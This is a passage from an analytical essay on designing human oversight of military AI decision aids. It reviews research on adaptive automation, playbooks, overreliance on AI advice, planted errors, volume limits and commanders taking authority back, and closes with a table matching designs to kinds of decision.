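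US fighter aircraft already use a simple form of shared authority. According to the National Academies, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System takes control when a crash is imminent and has saved several lives, although it may also make pilots complacent. Machine control is easy to justify in this case because pilots almost never intend to fly into the ground.

In *Teaming With Technology*, Jessica Johnson (2025) pooled 35 experiments that compared adaptive automation with manual control or a fixed level of automation. Adaptive automation reduced people's workload by about 0.50 standard deviations, improved task performance by 0.35, and improved a group of safety measures, including noticing critical events, by 0.30. It worked best when triggered by the operator's state and worst when triggered by the operator's performance, partly because people may resent a machine that takes over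 as soon as they slip. These figures are only a rough guide for a headquarters because they come from a single-author conference paper that combines very different tasks.

Rules that adjust the software's authority according to workload can conflict with rules that adjust it according to risk. During a mass attack, a workload rule gives the software more authority because the commander is overwhelmed, while a risk rule gives it less because a mistake could kill many people. An army has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority, and it can decide differently for different actions. The software might start tracking and jamming drones by itself but still need approval to fire towards a village. The enemy may also exploit a workload rule by sending cheap decoys until the software takes over.

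A commander can prepare for a change in the level of automation if she makes it herself, an approach called adaptable automation. The National Academies cite a review in which this generally did better on workload and performance than adaptive automation, where the software makes the change, though the review found few studies. But the commander may be too busy to change the setting when she most needs to. As a compromise, the software can suggest a change and wait for her to confirm it, though this gives her another question to answer in a crisis.

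### Plans the commander can call up

In the playbook approach, people and software work from plans set beforehand, and the commander calls one up by name. *Designing flexible interaction between humans and automation*, a 2007 paper by Miller and Parasuraman, models the approach on sports teams, where a coach can direct a whole team with a few words because the players know the play. The paper describes a prototype for planning drone missions.

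Suppose a brigade has rehearsed a play called "watch the bridge". Two drones circle the bridge, a third relays their video, and none of them may fire. If the link fails, the drones continue for ten minutes and then fly home. The commander calls the play and adds that the drones must stay south of the river, and the software chooses their routes. She has given one order instead of dozens, and her staff know roughly what to expect.

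Experiments cited by the National Academies found that plays reduced workload, even in conditions the plays weren't designed for. But the National Academies reported in 2022 that nobody had yet integrated playbooks with more advanced AI based on deep learning. They also warned that someone who gives such broad instructions may follow events less closely and miss the need to intervene. Plays take time to write and rehearse, and an observant enemy can learn them. They therefore suit recurring tasks, such as escorting a convoy, better than unexpected ones.

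### Guidance inside the software

With a playbook, the commander still has to call a play. Synthesized Command and Control, or SYNTHComm, would build her guidance into the software so that it influences every step. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University propose this design in *Synthesized Command & Control* (2026). They argue that final approval of a strike comes too late, because algorithms may already have positioned the forces and ranked the targets. Requiring human approval at every earlier step would sacrifice the speed that makes AI attractive, so they would instead translate the commander's intent into constraints and weights before the operation.

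Their article, published by Breaking Defense, borrows its mathematics from signal processing. A system's behaviour is a spectrum *A(f)*, where *f* is the frequency with which each component changes. Commander's intent and policy limits change slowly, while reactions to a passing target change fast. A weighting function *W(f)* strengthens or weakens each component. If it works like an ordinary filter, the behaviour that results is

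*S(f) = W(f) · A(f)*

Suppose a drone's tendency to chase passing targets has a strength of 0.8. A weight of 0.25 near a town cuts this to 0.2, while a weight of 1 over open sea leaves it at 0.8. The drone's main task keeps its full weight in both places.

Annett and Giordano's design is so far closer to a metaphor than a specification. The text defines *S* as the system's actual behaviour, while the diagram's caption calls it supervisory constraints. How fast something changes is also a poor guide to how much it matters. A school bus turning into the road is a fast-changing detail, but it should stop the strike. The design lets context amplify fast components, but somebody must first specify which contexts should do so. Some rules should also be absolute, because a ban on firing at a working hospital shouldn't be weighed against the value of a target.

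A month earlier, *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) gave people more to do during the operation. Its version of SYNTHComm requires human checkpoints when events cross defined escalation thresholds, and decision logs that others can audit. It allows more autonomy when time is short and requires more human involvement when the risk is high, but it doesn't settle what to do when time is short and the risk is high, as is often the case in war. Neither article reports a trial.

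An essay in War on the Rocks describes a case that guidance written in advance would handle poorly. Intelligence analysts have found an enemy commander responsible for many coalition deaths, and a strike on his compound would be lawful. But the compound is close to a site of great cultural importance, and he is in talks with a faction that is quietly exploring a ceasefire. He is also preparing to leave. A rule about cultural sites is easy to write beforehand, but the people who set the weights may not have known about the talks. Under British targeting doctrine, the legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully strike, and the policy adviser considers whether it should. Advance guidance is better suited to the legal question.

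Human subordinates also act on orders that someone wrote earlier, so the objection doesn't rule out SYNTHComm. But a good subordinate may notice that an order no longer makes sense. Software can refer unusual cases to a person only if it detects that they are unusual and the communications link still works. Testing can't cover every case, since 20 yes-or-no features of a situation produce more than a million combinations.

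### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

An army can also change how its officers receive the machine's advice, for example by asking for their own judgement first. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos studied 199 people online, who looked at pictures of meals and tried to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75 per cent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the advice.

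When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately were likely to follow it, doing so 64 per cent of the time, and they found the right ingredient only 8 per cent of the time. With the three slower designs, people followed the wrong advice 48 per cent of the time and found the right ingredient 27 per cent of the time. People without AI found it in 49 per cent of the same cases, so the slower designs recovered just under half of the accuracy lost when people saw the advice immediately.

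Over all cases, people were right about equally often, 57 per cent of the time with the slower designs and 56 per cent with immediate advice. The slower designs must therefore have made people less accurate when the AI was right, and the published averages imply a fall from about 72 to 67 per cent in those cases. That loss is worth accepting if following a wrong recommendation is much worse than rejecting a right one, as it often is with strikes. The three slower designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a simple delay. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, which suggests that officers may want to switch them off.

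*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes that people should not see the machine's advice. A person and the AI decide separately, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with more than 41,000 human judgements from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting faked videos. The method was right 4.45 percentage points more often than people who received AI advice.

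The second person had to decide in 22 to 49 per cent of cases, depending on the task. The headquarters with 50 recommendations a day would therefore have 11 to 25 more reviews. Daily review time would rise from 25 hours to between 30 and 38, so the headquarters might need a fifth reviewer.

The method also depends on an accurate AI. The method did 10.4 points better than AI advice when the AI was right, but 11.9 points worse when the AI was wrong, because people working separately often made the same mistake as the AI. If those figures held for any AI, the method would do worse overall than AI advice when the AI was right less than about 53 per cent of the time. Good decoys might reduce the AI's accuracy to that level. An army that mainly fears wrongful strikes could hold fire after every disagreement instead of asking a second person.

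In targeting, unlike in these experiments, the officer can't form her own judgment before she gets the software's advice, because nominating a house is itself advice. To judge independently, she would have to review a mixture of nominated and other houses without knowing which were which.

### Uncertainty and second opinions

The evidence that showing a machine's uncertainty helps people make better decisions is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people performed significantly better when they could see the AI's confidence. Buçinca and her co-authors found no significant benefit from adding a confidence score to an explanation. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a study in which scores led people to accept high-confidence advice more often, but their decisions did not improve because they struggled with the same cases as the AI. A low score at the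 road junction would warn the commander to look again, but it would help only if she had better information to consult.

People also tend to give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, as prospect theory describes. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reports that people decided better when the researchers used this theory to adjust an accurate confidence score. A commander may therefore decide better with a number that is not the true probability, but she could hardly use that number in a calculation or defend it at an inquiry.

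Changing how an AI presents its advice may only change how often people follow it. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested different ways of presenting advice from an AI that was right 75 per cent of the time. The presentation affected how often participants followed the advice, but not how well they told good advice from bad. When they overrode it, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Ryseff says explanations, too, have repeatedly made people more deferential without making teams more accurate. More encouragingly, explanations in the Israeli targeting experiments led to more thoughtful evaluation.

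Showing alternatives is the most direct answer to the triage trap, but the argument for it is mainly logical, and reviewing them takes time. If each of the 50 recommendations came with two alternatives that needed equally careful review, daily review time would rise from 25 hours to 75.

A second machine may also raise an objection that the first one missed. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) ran two studies with 348 people, who made predictions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. They received advice from one, three or five AIs, each right 70 per cent of the time. Small panels improved accuracy over a single AI, but larger ones brought no further gain. When the AIs largely agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting AI reduced the pressure to conform, while wide disagreement confused people.

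Agreement among advisers is weak evidence if they make the same mistakes. If three independent advisers were each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority would be right 78 per cent of the time, but three copies of one adviser would be right only 70 per cent of the time. An army should therefore choose each additional adviser for its ability to catch what the others miss. Ryseff gives the example of software that finds improvised bombs. A model that finds only a few well-hidden bombs can be more useful than one that finds many bombs soldiers would have seen anyway.

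The essay in War on the Rocks suggests a permanent AI critic that tests every targeting recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. Commanders have a personal reason to want one, since their careers and perhaps their freedom are at risk. But the critic would need different data from the system it checks. If both used the outdated record behind the strike on the school at Minab, both could approve the target.

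### Planted errors and limits on volume

Officers who usually receive good advice may stop checking for bad advice. In the review cited by Kahn and colleagues, consistently accurate aids produced more automation bias than aids whose accuracy varied, which gives this worry some support. A headquarters could respond by planting false recommendations among the real ones, much as airport security systems insert images of fake weapons into luggage X-rays.

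Suppose a headquarters plants two known errors a day for 30 days and spends an hour a day reviewing how one team handles them. If the team catches 42 of the 60, its detection rate is 70 per cent, give or take about 12 points. The headquarters can then use this measured rate in the override formula instead of a guess. The evidence for this method is indirect, because it comes from varying an aid's accuracy rather than from planting known errors. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than real ones. The headquarters must be certain that a false target can never reach the guns, so exercises are the safer place to start.

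One design limits the number of recommendations to what the staff can review. Four reviewers who need 30 minutes for each recommendation can handle 64 a day, so the software would send them no more than 64. A limit also forces someone to decide how many strikes there should be. The force would pass up some lawful targets, and whatever ranks the targets would gain influence because it determines which ones people see. The commander needs the power to lift the limit in an emergency, but if she lifts it every day, it no longer protects anyone's judgement. The case for a limit is mostly a matter of judgement, because the staffing arithmetic doesn't measure how much better reviewers decide when they have more time.

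### Practice and taking authority back

Unused skills fade, so a staff needs regular practice without its software. The National Academies reviewed research on adding periods of manual work to automated tasks. People were more engaged during those periods and teams performed better, and in one study people kept their skills better.

None of the 35 experiments in Johnson's review measured long-term retention of skills, and only two tested people's manual performance afterwards. One found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other suggested a slight decline after adaptive automation. A staff that works without its software one day in ten gives up roughly a tenth of the software's benefit, and the evidence doesn't yet show whether one day is enough to maintain skills. Practice with the software matters too, as Ryseff argues when he calls for bringing prototypes into exercises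 early.

Commanders need more than an off switch to take authority back, because people who have been watching a highly automated system often know too little about the situation to take over. Suppose a headquarters can stop its software in two seconds but needs 12 minutes to work out which drones are in the air and what orders they have. If the software was making one decision a minute, people will either miss 12 decisions or make them knowing almost nothing about the situation. A drill should therefore time both the stop and the first sound human decision. The NATO group, as cited by the National Academies, included time to engage with the system among its conditions for meaningful control, and a drill can show whether a headquarters has that time. Staying ready to take over requires training hours, spare staff and older tools that the army has to maintain.

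People can't take back authority over a machine they can't reach, so every machine needs a default for lost communications. A surveillance drone can fly home, and an armed drone can keep watching without firing. The default is harder to choose for a gun that protects a convoy, because the crews may die if it stops firing. It could keep the authority to fire at incoming missiles but lose the authority to fire at anything on the ground.

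### Matching the design to the decision

The table lists a suggested design for each of four kinds of decision. The decisions differ in how much time they allow, how often they recur, and how fully anyone can state the goal in advance.

| Decision | Suggested design | Main cost | Rests on evidence | Rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | Limits set beforehand, a veto when time allows, and an audit of every launch | Wrong limits can kill friendly crews or let a missile through | Inquiries show how little time crews have, and that broad criteria contributed to a fatal error | How narrow the limits should be, and whether a veto helps in the last seconds |
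| Deliberate targeting | An officer judges first, checks an independent source, then approves or refuses, with a limit on volume | About four reviewers for every 50 recommendations a day, and some lawful targets passed up | In a civilian experiment, slower designs, including judging first, reduced reliance on wrong advice | Whether this works for officers in combat, where to set the limit, and the value of planted errors |
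| Campaign planning | The staff draft a plan, software adds alternatives and criticism, and the commander chooses; playbooks cover recurring tasks | A slower start and more plans to read | Civilian teams did relatively better at creating than at choosing, and playbooks reduced workload in experiments | Whether drafting first protects a staff from anchoring on the software's plan |
| The decision to go to war | Political leaders decide; software supplies information and objections, and their silence never counts as consent | Delay, and perhaps the loss of surprise | Very little, because such decisions are too rare and too different to test | Nearly all of it |
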